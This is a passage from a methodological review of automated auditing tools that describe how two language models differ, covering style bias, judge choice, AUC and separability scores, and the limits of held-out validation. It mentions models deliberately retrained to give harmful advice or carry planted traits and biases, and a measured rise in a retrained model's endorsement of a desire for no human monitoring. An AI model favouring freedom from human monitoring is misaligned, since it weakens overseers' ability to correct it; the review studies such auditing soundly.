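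The comparison with and without the instruction to avoid themes already covered is the closest thing to an experiment on selection. Without that instruction, GPT-5 returned more often to easily detected differences, and the average AUC for reasoning distillation rose. Pope and colleagues didn't count how many of the resulting descriptions were about style.

It's less clear how much merging contributes. VibeCheck keeps the axes that come up most often across its batches, which should favor differences visible in every batch. The grouping step that Kempf and colleagues use also depends on recurring notes, but it kept the description of harmful advice, probably because 1,000 pairs of answers supplied enough examples. Someone could measure the effect by comparing the share of stylistic claims before and after merging. This would take little work because the describer has already written both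 lists.

The evidence is mixed on whether VibeCheck's requirement that its two judges agree also favors style. Judges might agree more about style because bold type is easier to see than a value. For Llama 3, kappa was 0.64 for the use of bold and italics and 0.41 for acknowledging limitations. But it was only 0.32 for the use of personal pronouns, which a program could count, and 0.53 for comments on ethics.

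The explanations from frequency, small samples and merging are therefore inferences, and the evidence on selection is indirect. An experimenter could separate the effect of frequency from a bias toward reporting style by planting differences in content and in style. One copy of a model would express a political view in 20% of its answers, and another would write 20% of its answers as bullet points. The experimenter would then repeat both conditions at 5% and 80%. If describers reported the bullet points more often than the view at the same frequency, they would have a bias toward style that frequency can't explain.

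### When a difference in style is worth reporting

A description of style can be the most useful part of a report. Retraining shortened the Qwen model's answers from 496 tokens to 68, and an auditor using only the feature-based method would have missed this. That method records whether a feature is active anywhere in an answer, so it doesn't measure length directly. It did report shorter answers from the retrained Gemma model, but in a description that also mentions the end-of-text marker.

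Differences in length and layout are also the easiest to confirm, because a program can count them. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the increase in tables in the Gemini preview this way, and a similar check showed that the share of answers with typeset equations had risen from 5.2% to 11.1%. These changes were undocumented and could matter a good deal to a developer whose software displays answers as plain text.

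A change in style may also be a symptom of a less obvious problem, which an auditor who ignored style would miss. For example, the model with ten edited facts often answered personality statements with rating scales, while its results on the older agreement test changed by only about 0.015 on average. Pope and colleagues suspect that the model learned to do this from the question format of the edits.

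Claims about style take up space that other claims need. If three of ten axes are about length, only seven are left for everything else. Claims that sound independent may also have the same cause. An answer of 68 tokens has little room for examples, headings or warnings, so a describer could report the lack of each as a separate finding. One description of the Gemma model was that the retrained version gave shorter answers, and another was that the original gave more structured explanations with section headings. These two claims applied to 83.0% and 86.8% of prompts, so they probably describe much the same change.

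A describer may also mistake length for quality. One of VibeCheck's axes for news summaries is "depth of explanation". In Dunlap and colleagues' example, Command X's summary of a fossil find adds where the remains came from and compares the animal's size with Usain Bolt's height. The shorter summary by TNLG, an older model, leaves out both details, but neither detail explains anything. Similarly, Llama 405B spells out that multiplying 2 by 6 gives 12, which lengthens its solution but adds no depth.

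Calling a longer answer "deeper" makes a difference in length sound like a recommendation. A simple safeguard would be to require countable terms, such as "longer" or "uses more headings", wherever they exist, and to have a program check the count. A describer could still claim greater depth, but it would have to state what the longer answer explains that the shorter one leaves out.

### Asking for content and capping the length

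The easiest remedy is to tell the describing model to look for content, as Pope and colleagues do. They don't report a comparison without this instruction, so its effect is unknown. Even with the instruction, GPT-5 reported style. The first category in its final table for the distilled model is "Style and Focus", and the first theme there, about staying on topic, cites 26 validated descriptions. Other themes concern honesty, human oversight and discrimination, but the Persona prompts ask about those subjects, so GPT-5 might have found them without the instruction.

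Rerunning the Persona contexts without that sentence would cost about $12 at their prices. To interpret the result, someone would have to label each claim as style or content without knowing which instruction produced it.

Dunlap and colleagues use a similar instruction for a different purpose. They prompt language model judges to choose the better of two answers without letting length influence the decision. They don't report whether the instruction works.

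A cap limits length more reliably than an instruction does, but it only reduces the difference in length between two models' answers. If the 112-token limit that Pope and colleagues use were applied to the two Qwen models, most of the original's answers would probably stop at 112 tokens, and the retrained model's would average 68 at most. If nearly all of the original's answers reached the limit, they would still be at least 1.6 times as long as the retrained model's on average, compared with 7.3 times without the limit.

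The cap also gives the describer a new clue, because one model's answers would usually end properly and the other's would break off mid-sentence. A describer that isn't told about the limit might report that the original fails to finish its answers. And if a model puts its warnings at the end, the cap will cut them off, and the describer may report that the model doesn't give any. Longer outputs cost more, but they avoid both problems.

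### Rewriting the outputs

Another approach is to have a language model rewrite the outputs in a common style. Yang and colleagues tried this to test whether their report cards depended on style. They worried that a card about mathematics could help a reader recognize a model's answers by its verbal habits while describing its ability poorly.

In the test that matches cards to answers, Yang and colleagues also tried replacing the cards with sample answers from each target, usually four. On questions about whether a model would accept changes to its goals, the samples led to the right match 90% of the time, compared with 74% for the cards. On high school physics, the cards did better, at 73% to 59%. Yang and colleagues suspected that the samples did well on the first topic partly because some targets used distinctive phrases, such as "As an AI language model".

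They therefore had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase the answers to the exam questions. Paraphrasing didn't remove enough style from the answers about goals and other risks, so they cut the reasoning from those and kept only the final choice. Accuracy fell more with the sample answers than with the cards, which now did best. This is good evidence that the cards described what the targets knew or chose, not just how they wrote.

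But the experiment removed style only from the answers used to test the cards. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the cards after reading the original answers, so the result doesn't show whether a describer would make different claims if it read rewritten answers. Exam questions are also a favorable case, because every answer is right or wrong and the describer always has some content to report.

Rewriting the outputs could change what they say. The rewriting model might correct a false statement or soften a dangerous recommendation. A faithful paraphrase of a 496-token answer will usually still be long, and summarizing every answer to 60 words would equalize the length but lose detail from the longer ones. A researcher could check for lost or altered content by planting known errors in the outputs and counting how many remain after rewriting.

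It may be better to give the describer the original outputs and use rewritten ones, with style differences removed, only to check the finished claims. A judge would score each claim on both sets. If the AUC for "more thoughtful" fell from 0.80 on the originals to 0.50 on the rewritten outputs, the judge had probably been relying on style. A claim that kept most of its AUC would be more likely to concern content.

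### Measuring and matching length

A researcher can measure how well length alone separates two models without using a language model, by computing the AUC from each output's token count instead of a judge's rating. (If the target usually writes less, the AUC falls below 0.5, and the researcher can reverse the order.) If length alone gives an AUC of 0.75, a description such as "gives more thoughtful answers" that also scores 0.75 may reflect only a difference in length.

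Dunlap et al., Kempf et al. and Pope et al. don't report this baseline. The average lengths for the Qwen models help, but they aren't enough to calculate the AUC, which depends on how much the two ranges of lengths overlap. The baseline would also show how much of the length difference remained under the 112-token limit.

Yang and colleagues compared the report cards with a simple baseline, a rule that uses no description and assigns the better set of answers to whichever model has the higher overall score. On high school chemistry, the rule was right 70% of the time and the cards 71%. On biology, both scored 62%. Without the baseline, someone could easily think that 71% meant the cards had captured a lot about how the models do chemistry.

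A token count and a description could have the same AUC but separate different outputs. To check, a researcher can pair outputs from the two models that have nearly the same length and calculate the judge's AUC on those pairs alone. If the judge had been treating length as thoughtfulness, the AUC should fall to about 0.5. The describer could also read only matched pairs, so that there would be little difference in total length to report.

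Matching works poorly when the models differ as much as the two Qwen models do. Few of the original's answers would be as short as 68 tokens, and those few might mostly be replies to greetings or simple factual questions. We wouldn't learn much about either model's investment advice from a description based on them.

Matching outputs by length can also hide the behavior that the auditor wants to find. Suppose the retrained model writes less because it leaves out warnings. Matching will then select the original model's answers that contain few warnings, so the difference between the models will look smaller than it is. An auditor should therefore report the result for all outputs as well as for the matched ones.

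People who compare models by preference ran into this problem earlier, because judges tend to favor longer answers. In 2024, AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model picks the better of two answers, added a length-controlled score. The score comes from a statistical model that includes the difference in length and estimates how often each model would win if that difference were zero.

VibeCheck could easily adopt this idea by adding the difference in token count as an input to its classifier. If "depth of explanation" no longer improved the predictions once length was included, there would be little reason to report it as a separate finding. Unlike matching, this method uses all the outputs. But for models whose outputs differ in length as much as 68 and 496 tokens, it would have to estimate what happens at equal lengths from very few examples.

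### Looking where style doesn't separate the models

The remaining remedy is to explain as much as possible by style and then examine the rest. VibeCheck does something similar when it sends the items its classifier gets wrong back to GPT-4o. But these later rounds may still produce axes about style, since their prompt lists exclamation points and slang as possible new axes.

A stricter version would start with a classifier using only measures of style, such as token count and heading count. The describer would then read the outputs that this classifier can't assign to either model. If the classifier were right about 72% of the time, as the blind list was, it would misclassify about 230 of the 839 items, enough for several rounds.

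Items for which the classifier gives each model about a 50% chance would be safer to choose than misclassified ones, because their style doesn't indicate either model. If the target usually writes more, the misclassified items will include many in which it happened to write less, and a describer that read only those might report that the target is brief.

On the math problems, VibeCheck's five stylistic axes identified the model 97.1% of the time, so they were wrong on about six of the 218 test items. On image captions, its axes were wrong on about three of 346. VibeCheck runs another round only if there are more than 20 errors, so it would stop in both cases, even though the models might still differ in other ways.

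Kempf and colleagues instead keep the stylistic descriptions but rate them as less interesting. In their rubric, they tell raters to mark down purely stylistic differences unless these clearly matter, so the low ratings for shorter answers and tables are partly a result of the instructions. The ratings are also a poor guide to what an auditor should read first. The plain statement that the retrained Qwen model gives unethical, dangerous or harmful advice received 2.67, while the description of its use of connecting words in sentences that encourage harmful actions received 4.33.

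It would probably work better to have a program report the countable differences. It can measure length, headings, tables and bold type for both models and put the results in a short table at the start of the report. The describer would see that table and be told to report what it doesn't cover. The reader would still learn that the answers had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68, and the describer could use its 100 words for other differences.

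## How a description is scored on held-out outputs, and how the score depends on the judge

Most claims in a description need a judge, because a program can count headings but can't tell whether an answer avoids taking sides. Researchers turn the judge's answers into a score in several ways. Pope and colleagues calculate an AUC, Dunlap and colleagues a separability score, Kempf and colleagues a frequency and an accuracy, and Yang and colleagues a contrastive accuracy. In VERBA, Doda and colleagues compared small classifiers and had a language model predict a classifier's answers from the description.

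| Score | What the judge reads with the description | What the judge answers | Result of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | One output | A number from 0 to 100 | 0.5 |
| Separability | Two outputs for the same prompt | Which is higher on the axis, or neither | 0 |
| Frequency and accuracy | Two outputs for the same prompt | Which fits better, or neither | Accuracy of 50% |
| Contrastive accuracy | Two targets' answers to a quiz, and a description of each | Which description belongs to which answers | 50% |
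| Prediction accuracy | New cases with one model's answers | The other model's answers | Depends on how often the models agree |

### One output or two

An AUC compares every output of one model with every output of the other, so most comparisons mix answers to different prompts. This makes comparative claims harder to confirm. Suppose the target answers a request for a story in 400 words and a factual question in 20, while the other model uses 500 and 40. The target's answer is shorter on both prompts. But even if the judge's scores rank all four answers correctly by length, the AUC is only 0.75, because the target's story is longer than the other model's factual answer. The judge also has to rate how short a 400-word answer is without the other model's answer to compare it with.

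VibeCheck avoids this by comparing two outputs for the same prompt. Each verdict is 1 for the described model, −1 for the other or 0 for a tie, and the separability score is the average verdict. In the example, it would be 1.0, the maximum. Calculating 0.5 + separability/2 puts the score on the same scale as AUC and gives the share of comparisons the described model wins, with ties counted as half. The result is also 1.0, but the AUC for the same description and outputs is 0.75, so an AUC from one study can't be compared directly with a separability score from another.

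Dunlap and colleagues average the verdicts of two judges and round halves away from zero, so the target gets the full point if one judge picks it and the other calls a tie. If the judges pick different models, the result is a tie.

The AUC can also fall below 0.5. On the questions about misconceptions, GPT-5 sometimes described how the two models' mistakes differed without making clear which model made which mistakes. A judge could then tell the models' outputs apart but attribute them to the wrong models. An AUC of 0.30 indicates as much separation as one of 0.70, but Pope and colleagues test only for values above 0.5, so these descriptions fail. That seems right, since they would also mislead a reader about which model had changed.

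### Frequency and accuracy

Kempf and colleagues use the same three verdicts as VibeCheck but report two numbers, the frequency f (the share of pairs in which the judge doesn't declare a tie) and the accuracy a (the share of those pairs in which it picks the right model). Separability combines them as f(2a − 1), so a behavior in 10% of pairs with perfect accuracy and one in every pair with 55% accuracy both score 0.10. The evidence for the first is much stronger. With 500 held-out pairs, the judge picks the right model in all 50 pairs where the first behavior appears, which would happen by chance less than once in a trillion tries. For the second, it picks the right model in 275 of 500 pairs, and chance would produce a result at least that good about 1.4% of the time. Among a hundred useless descriptions, one or two would probably do as well.

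Reporting both frequency and accuracy is clearly better, but they depend more on how the judge answers than separability does. Suppose a behavior occurs in 10% of pairs, always in the target's output. The judge recognizes all of these, but in another 30% of pairs it picks whichever output it reads first instead of answering "neither". If the order is random, these mistakes are split evenly between the two models on average. The measured frequency is then 40% and the accuracy is 25/40, or 62.5%. Separability is still 0.10 on average because the mistakes cancel out. A reader who saw only the frequency and accuracy would wrongly conclude that the behavior is common and an unreliable sign of the target.

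This could happen in practice, because the instructions in the study by Kempf and colleagues discourage "neither". Before giving that answer, the judge must apply four tie-breakers, one of which is to prefer the output with fewer contradictions of the description. The judge also evaluates up to ten descriptions at once, so each could affect its verdict on the others.

We can check the judge against a count for one claim, the description about tables. The two Gemini versions drew tables in 13.9% and 0.7% of answers, so a perfect judge would find that the description applies to roughly 14% of pairs and is right about 95% of the time. The judge's figures on the held-out prompts were 11.4% and 96.5%, and sampling could explain the difference. But tables are about the easiest thing to recognize in an answer, so this result doesn't show that the judge is equally good at recognizing unethical advice.

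### Matching answers and predicting them

Contrastive accuracy is the share of attempts in which the judge matches the descriptions to the right sets of answers. In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues used 120 three-question quizzes for each of 72 ordered pairs of models, or 8,640 attempts per topic. They averaged the results over both orders, so a judge that always gave the same answer in both orders would score exactly 50%.

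The score depends on how much the judge reads, so it can rise without the descriptions getting any better. On high school physics, a judge that could reason before answering was right 66% of the time with one question per quiz and 76% with three. In another comparison, the judge's accuracy was 61% when it was given a description of only one model and 68% when it was given descriptions of both.

VERBA's prediction test has a different complication, because two classifiers usually agree. If they disagree on a share d of the cases, then

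overall accuracy = d × (accuracy on disagreements) + (1 − d) × (accuracy on agreements)

The overall accuracy of about 79% for the best descriptions on the Blood dataset therefore doesn't show, by itself, that they explain how the classifiers differ. If the classifiers disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, a description would score the same if it led to correct predictions on every case where they agreed but only 7% of the cases where they disagreed.

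### How many judgments a test needs

A useless description will rarely get an AUC of exactly 0.5. Its AUC varies from one sample of outputs to the next, with a standard error of about 1/√(3N), where N is the total number of judgments, half of them on each model's outputs. The smallest AUC that counts as significant is therefore about

0.5 + z / √(3N)

Here z is the number of standard errors that the test demands. For a single test at the 5% level, z is 1.64. For the first of 135 descriptions to pass under the correction for multiple tests, it is 3.37. Pope and colleagues used more judgments where they expected smaller differences:

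| Experiment | Judgments per description | Smallest significant AUC, single test | Smallest significant AUC, strict correction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Planted traits | 80 | 0.607 | 0.719 |
| Reasoning distillation | 120 | 0.587 | 0.679 |
| Knowledge editing | 200 | 0.567 | 0.638 |
| Unlearning | 400 | 0.548 | 0.598 |

The last column applies when only one description passes. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the limit becomes easier to meet as more descriptions pass, so whether a description counts as "validated" depends partly on the others tested with it. For reasoning distillation on the Persona prompts, where about 108 of 135 descriptions passed, the lowest passing AUC averaged 0.593. A description with an AUC of 0.60 would pass in that group, but it would fail if the other 134 were useless.

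The different numbers of judgments also affect comparisons between interventions. An average of ten descriptions of the unlearned model passed on the BOLD prompts, with a mean AUC of 0.588. About half of these would probably have failed even an uncorrected test if they had been scored with only the 120 judgments used for reasoning distillation. Comparing these ten with the 25 that passed for distillation therefore understates how much more distillation changed the model.

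A description right at the limit passes only about half the time, so a dependable test needs more judgments than these limits imply. Pope and colleagues calculate that an 80% chance of detecting a true AUC of 0.62 requires 144 judgments for a single test and 412 under the strict correction.

Rare behaviors can need far more judgments. Harmful advice that appears in 3.4% of outputs has an AUC of only about 0.517. If the judge's scores on all other outputs are noise, detecting it with 80% probability under the strict correction would take about 20,000 judgments. About 900 would be enough if the judge gave every output without harmful advice the same score, because no noise would hide the difference. So for a rare behavior, it's better to ask the judge whether the behavior is present than to ask for a score from 0 to 100. At the prices Pope and colleagues report, 20,000 judgments would cost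 less than two dollars, but the experimenter would also need 10,000 new outputs from each model.

These calculations assume that the outputs are independent. Pope and colleagues had only 817 questions about misconceptions, divided into 15 contexts, so they collected between 20 and 100 answers to each question to get enough outputs. Twenty answers to one question are weaker evidence about new questions than one answer to each of twenty questions, so the real uncertainty for this set is probably larger than the formula gives.

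VibeCheck uses a separability cutoff of 0.05 regardless of the number of items, so a useless axis is much more likely to pass by luck in a small sample. If each verdict were 1 or −1 at random, separability would be more than 0.05 from zero about 15% of the time with the 839 items in the main comparison, and about 46% of the time with the 218 math problems. Ties would lower both figures.

### Changing the judge

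A weak judge can make a good description look useless. Yang and colleagues had several versions of Llama match report cards to answers on four exam topics. Llama 3.1 405B was right 70% to 84% of the time, depending on the topic, while Llama 3 8B was right only 43% to 49% of the time, which is worse than guessing. On physics, the two judges' scores differed by 34 percentage points. Revising the cards in stages to improve them raised the physics score by only 5 points, from 64% to 69%.

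A strong judge's score may also partly reflect the judge's own ability to answer the questions. On exam questions, Llama 3.1 405B can often work out the right answers and then attribute the better set of answers to the model with the more favorable card. It would only need to know which card was more favorable, and could ignore most of the details in the cards.

Pope and colleagues tested how the judge affects behavioral descriptions by repeating their three case studies with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and GPT-5-nano in place of Qwen3-Next-80B. The counts below are averages over the three prompt banks, and the AUCs include descriptions that didn't pass.

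| Intervention | Judge | Validated descriptions | Average AUC |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Reasoning distillation | Qwen | 52.7 | 0.675 |
| Reasoning distillation | Gemini | 53.3 | 0.677 |
| Reasoning distillation | GPT-5-nano | 44.7 | 0.636 |
| Knowledge editing | Qwen | 29.3 | 0.627 |
| Knowledge editing | Gemini | 14.0 | 0.567 |
| Knowledge editing | GPT-5-nano | 16.7 | 0.585 |
| Unlearning | Qwen | 3.3 | 0.502 |
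| Unlearning | Gemini | 0.3 | 0.480 |
| Unlearning | GPT-5-nano | 0.7 | 0.490 |

All three judges ranked the interventions in the same order, with distillation changing the model most and unlearning least. An auditor who wanted only that ranking could have used any of them. But for knowledge editing, Qwen validated 88 of the 200 descriptions and Gemini only 42, so an auditor using Gemini would have reported less than half as many side effects. Gemini had matched Qwen almost exactly on distillation, so a judge that does well on a large change may not be good enough for a subtle one.

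The counts may somewhat overstate or understate the judge's effect, because Pope and colleagues say they re-ran the full pipeline for each judge, so GPT-5 may have written new descriptions each time. But when the judges scored the same descriptions, Qwen's AUCs for knowledge editing were significantly higher than Gemini's or GPT-5-nano's on all three prompt banks, so new descriptions can't be the only cause of the gap. Plain accuracy was nearly the same for all three judges, at 60.2% for Qwen, 59.9% for Gemini and 60.2% for GPT-5-nano, so the judge's effect also depends on which score is used.

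Qwen's higher AUC probably means that it was better at using the descriptions to tell the edited model's outputs from the original's. Scoring every output more generously wouldn't raise the AUC, because the order of the outputs would stay the same.

The judges often disagreed about which descriptions were best. Pope and colleagues compared the 20% of descriptions with the highest AUCs under Qwen with the top 20% under each alternative judge. The Jaccard index ranged from 0.18 to 0.67. On BOLD, where the top 20% is ten descriptions, an index of 0.67 means that the two sets share eight descriptions, and 0.18 means that they share three. Two random sets of ten would share two on average. The lowest value comes from unlearning, where most descriptions score close to chance, so little separates the best from the rest. But even for distillation on the Persona prompts, only 15 of the top 27 descriptions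 were the same.

Some of these overlap figures may be wrong. The reported index is identical for Gemini and GPT-5-nano for distillation and editing on all three prompt banks, and for unlearning on the questions about misconceptions. The matches on the misconceptions questions could easily be chance, because the top fifth there is only three descriptions and the index has only four possible values. The four matches on the larger banks are less likely to be chance, especially as the two judges' correlations with Qwen differ in every row. They may come from a reporting error, in which case some of the figures are right for only one of the two judges.

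### Shortening a description

A judge's score also depends on how much the description includes. When Pope and colleagues shortened the description based on narcissism prompts, its AUC fell from 0.900 to 0.746. But shortening raised the AUC of a description about LGBTQ rights from 0.731 to 0.753, and that of one about human monitoring from 0.730 to 0.789. Across all 16 cases, including four descriptions of the unlearned model, the AUC fell in 12.

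The first of these rises is small enough to be chance. A real improvement is also possible, because a long description can contain details from the describer's sample that happen to fit the other model's held-out outputs. Removing those details would give the judge a clearer criterion.

When the models are similar, shortening a description can determine whether it passes. The AUC of the best description of the unlearned model fell from 0.644 to 0.570 when it was shortened, and the lowest passing AUC for that model on BOLD averaged 0.569. The shortened version keeps the claim that the original model gives concrete facts about religious denominations while the unlearned model leaves blanks or answers vaguely, and mainly omits the examples. The full description's AUC may not apply to a shorter version, so anyone who plans to publish one should test it separately.

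### Choosing judges and using them fairly

The simplest safeguard is to use several judges and report their scores separately, because an average would hide that Qwen validated twice as many descriptions of the edited model as Gemini did. A description that passes with both is safer to report, and one that passes only with Qwen could be tested on more outputs before anyone discards it. VibeCheck drops an axis if the kappa between its two judges is below 0.2. That removes the vaguest axes, but the threshold is low, and two judges can agree because they make the same mistake. Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge that the inexpensive judges they use are often wrong.

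People should also check some of the judge's verdicts. Yang and colleagues collected 230 ratings of report cards from 18 volunteers and had a language model rate the same excerpts. When the model had the same instructions as the volunteers, its ratings correlated with theirs at 0.27 for relevance, 0.31 for informativeness and only 0.04 for clarity. Rating a description is a different task from applying it to outputs, but these results are a reason not to assume a judge reads a description as a person would.

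A judge that compares two outputs should do so in both orders. Kempf and colleagues randomize the order, so a preference for the first output doesn't favor either model overall. But verdicts based on position still count toward frequency and move accuracy toward 50%. VibeCheck counts a verdict that changes with the order as a tie. In the earlier example, this rule would restore the frequency to 10% and the accuracy to 100%, but it requires twice as many judgments.

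The judge should also come from a different model family than the describer, as in the main experiments by Pope and colleagues and Yang and colleagues. VibeCheck only partly does this, because GPT-4o writes the axes and GPT-4o-mini is one of the two judges.

The score may also depend on whether the judge is related to the target. VibeCheck's other judge, Llama 3 70B, was also one of the models being compared, and Llama 3.1 405B was both a judge and one of the nine targets in the main test of the report cards. Language models sometimes favor their own outputs. If Llama 3 rates its own answers as more engaging, an axis about engagement could pass for that reason alone.

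There is little evidence on how much it matters whether the judge and the model that wrote the description come from the same family. GPT-5-nano comes from the same developer as GPT-5, but its AUCs for GPT-5's descriptions were lower than Qwen's. This is some evidence against a large same-family advantage, though GPT-5-nano is a small model and might have done even worse with another developer's descriptions. A researcher could test this by having GPT-5 and a Qwen model each describe the same outputs, and having judges from both families score both sets of descriptions. If each judge gave relatively higher AUCs to descriptions from its own family, the researcher could measure the advantage and allow for it.

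## Whether predicting held-out outputs is enough to call a description reliable

One way to test a description of how two models differ is to have a judge use it to predict which model wrote each new output. The judge isn't told where any output came from, so without real information it would get an AUC of about 0.5. If the AUC is clearly higher after the correction for multiple tests, the models almost certainly differ, and something in the description helped the judge detect the difference.

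On this view, it hardly matters whether another run would have produced the same description. A weather forecast is good if it turns out to be right, however it was made. If two runs give different descriptions and both predict new outputs, the reader has learned two things about the model.

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) support part of this argument in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. They showed a language model pairs of answers and people's choices between them, and had it write principles to explain the choices. A judge then used the principles to predict choices it hadn't seen. In one test, they reversed every choice, so the answer people had rejected was labeled as preferred. The judge matched 27% of the reversed choices when it picked the answer it rated better, and 66% when it followed the principles. Without the principles, the judge usually picked the answer labeled as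 rejected, so the improvement must have come from information in the principles.

Testing on unseen data also removes a good deal of false success. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) used a majority vote of 30 such principles to predict which of two answers people would choose. The predictions were right 69.5% of the time on the data used to select the principles, but 60.7% of the time on held-out data. Guessing would give 50%, so almost half of the apparent advantage disappeared.

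But an AUC above 0.5 shows only that the judge's scores differ between the models, not that they differ for the reason given in the description. Someone who relies on a description usually also assumes that each of its claims is true and that it omits nothing important.

### Different descriptions can pass the same test

When Pope and colleagues planted traits in Gemini, GPT-5 wrote a validated description for 98.8% of the contexts unrelated to the trait, but on average it wrote one that named the trait for only 65%. For about a third of these contexts, its description passed the test without naming the trait. These descriptions had an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for those that named the trait.

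Raising the pass mark would help only somewhat. The AUCs had standard deviations of 0.06 and 0.03. If they were roughly normally distributed, a pass mark of 0.93 would keep 84% of the descriptions that named the trait and 31% of those that didn't. Testing the descriptions in other contexts separates the two groups only slightly better. The averages there were further apart, at 0.92 and 0.82, but the scores also varied more.

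Pope and colleagues reply that descriptions that didn't name the planted trait typically captured a related but less specific one. For example, if the planted trait were an interest in acquiring wealth, a description might say that the model is ambitious, which would still be true and useful.

Some descriptions may instead have reported a side effect of the instruction. The experimenters told only one copy of Gemini to answer as a particular kind of person and to speak "as if these are your own opinions". When that person was a Hindu, GPT-5 began its description by saying that the other copy "consistently speaks as a neutral AI". Mentioning only this contrast would probably be enough to tell the two copies apart for any of the 36 traits, but it wouldn't identify the planted trait. The experimenters could remove this clue by giving the other copy the same instruction with an unremarkable persona.

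The clearest case is opposition to LGBTQ rights, which GPT-5 named in only 10% of unrelated contexts, or three or four out of 35. The number of validated descriptions per trait averaged 34.6 with a standard deviation of 0.8, so even this trait must have had about 30, most of which named something else. Those descriptions may still have been correct, because Gemini seems to have mostly resisted the instruction, and a description that named the trait might have been false.

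Very different explanations can predict people's preferences about equally well. Clifford and colleagues had DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini each write and apply principles for PRISM, a collection of people's preferences in conversations with chatbots. The two sets of principles matched 65.7% and 66.0% of the held-out choices, respectively. DeepSeek's principles favored answers that show understanding of the user's concern, focus on relationships or stay in character. GPT-4o-mini's favored answers that invite the user to say more, recommend regular maintenance or give advice about cash flow. The researchers picked this pair because the scores were so close, so the example doesn't show how often such different principles predict equally well.

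Findeis and colleagues had expected this and called such a list a "lossy", non-unique summary of the data. The comparison with behavioral descriptions is imperfect, because a judge predicting people's preferences can fall back on its own idea of a good answer, while a judge telling two unnamed models apart cannot. On one set of ordinary preferences, judges did about as well without principles as with them, so two useless lists could both score well above chance.

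Held-out testing is still useful despite these two results. If two true descriptions of the same models both pass, the test has worked. But a reader who has seen only one of them shouldn't conclude that it describes the main difference between the models, or the one that the developer introduced.

### A false claim can pass along with a true one

Pope and colleagues warn that validating a description doesn't show that every clause in it is accurate. They say their descriptions contain so many clauses because combining several clues makes the models easier to tell apart.

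Suppose a description says that the target "gives short answers and rarely makes up facts". The first claim is true, but the second is false, because the target makes up facts more often than the other model. The judge gives an output one point for each claim that fits.

| Claim | Target's outputs that fit | Other model's outputs that fit | AUC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gives short answers | 90% | 10% | 0.90 |
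| Rarely makes up facts | 60% | 70% | 0.45 |
| Both together | | | 0.78 |

If the two claims are independent within each model, the target's outputs get two points 54% of the time, one point 42% of the time and none 4% of the time. The other model's outputs get these scores 7%, 66% and 27% of the time. A random output from the target therefore scores higher than one from the other model 62% of the time and ties 33% of the time, which gives an AUC of 0.78. With the 120 judgments that Pope and colleagues used for reasoning distillation, this description would pass even under the strictest correction.

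The false claim lowered the AUC from 0.90 to 0.78, but nobody would notice the drop without testing the first claim separately. If the judge couldn't recognize made-up facts, it might give every output the same mark for the second claim, and the false claim would then leave the AUC at 0.90.

Something like this may have happened with the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. GPT-5 wrote that, on prompts about human monitoring of AI, the original model gave contradictory answers and irrelevant anecdotes, while the retrained model stayed focused on safety trade-offs and considered monitoring generally appropriate. This description's AUC was 0.730 on other prompts about monitoring and 0.846 in other contexts. Few prompts in those other contexts concern monitoring, so most of the 0.846 must come from the claims about focus and anecdotes.

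The only other available measurement is evidence against the claim about monitoring. On the older test of agreement with the Persona statements, the retrained model's probability of endorsing a desire for no human monitoring rose by 0.077. That test measures only whether the model would begin its answer with yes or no, so its full answers might still be more favorable to monitoring. The claim may be true, but the AUC is poor evidence for it.

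The problem is more serious when the doubtful claim is alarming. In one validated description of the model with ten edited facts, GPT-5 wrote that the model mixed religious and self-help marketing, sometimes endorsed global influence and occasionally quoted explicit hate speech. The description had an AUC of 0.607, but we can't tell whether the claim about hate speech, which a developer would care about most, helped the judge.

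The best reply is that this is a weakness of long descriptions. If GPT-5 had written one claim at a time, each claim would have needed its own score. That is a good reason to change the format, but it doesn't make the existing validated descriptions with several claims any more reliable.

### Rare behavior and true descriptions that fail

In the study by Kempf and colleagues, the description of the retrained Qwen model's harmful advice applied to only 17 of the 500 held-out pairs, and it was right on all 17. A description with a true accuracy of 84% would still get all 17 right about 5% of the time, so the one-sided 95% lower bound on the accuracy is only 84%.

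Another description of the same model was less accurate but has stronger evidence. According to this description, the model's advice tends to be counterintuitive, potentially harmful or contrary to common practice. It applied to 86 pairs and was right on 83 (96.5%), which gives a lower bound of about 91%. Raising the first description's lower bound to 95% would require 59 cases, all correct. At a frequency of 3.4%, that would take about 1,700 pairs.

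This is a strong objection to using the AUC as the only test, because the AUC for such a rare behavior is so close to 0.5 that a true and important claim would probably fail. It isn't a strong objection to held-out testing in general, since 17 cases out of 17 leave little doubt about which model gives harmful advice more often, and more data would reduce the remaining uncertainty.

A true description can also fail when the behavior isn't rare. GPT-5 wrote that the original model was more straightforwardly utilitarian than the one retrained to forget Harry Potter, which put more weight on rules and on the difficulty of maximizing happiness. The agreement test supports this description, since the probability of agreeing with utilitarian statements fell by 0.089 after retraining. But the description's AUC was 0.543, so it failed. A useless description would score at least that high about 7%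 of the time.

None of the 135 Persona descriptions of this model passed. Pope and colleagues consider this correct, since the pipeline shouldn't report differences in values and personality when the retraining hasn't changed them. That is a fair conclusion about large differences, but even with 400 judgments per description, the test could easily have missed a modest change in the model's values, and the utilitarian description may describe one.

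### What a passing description leaves out

An auditor could describe the model trained on risky advice by saying only that it "gives shorter answers". This description would predict held-out outputs very well but omit the dangerous advice. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation covers only the differences a method has found and can't show whether it missed others. For example, neither of their methods detected the gender assumption trained into Gemma, although most of the descriptions they produced predicted held-out outputs well.

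No description is complete, and a single true claim doesn't become unreliable because it leaves out other true statements. But people also use these descriptions to decide whether a model is safe to release, and for that purpose an omission can be as harmful as an error.

Comparing repeated runs can give an estimate of how many true claims they all missed, which a held-out score can't. Suppose two runs each report 10 true claims and share 6 of them. The first run found 6 of the second run's 10 claims, so perhaps it finds about 60% of all true claims. That would put the total at 10/0.6, or about 17. The two runs reported 14 different claims, so about three would be missing from both. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping.

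The estimate assumes that every claim is equally easy to find. Describers tend to find common behaviors in every run and miss rare ones, so the true number of missing claims is probably higher. The estimate would still be useful as a minimum. If the two runs had shared only 2 of their 10 claims, the estimated total would be 50, and a reader would know that the reports had missed most of the differences. The AUCs could be the same in both cases, so stability matters even if every reported claim is true.

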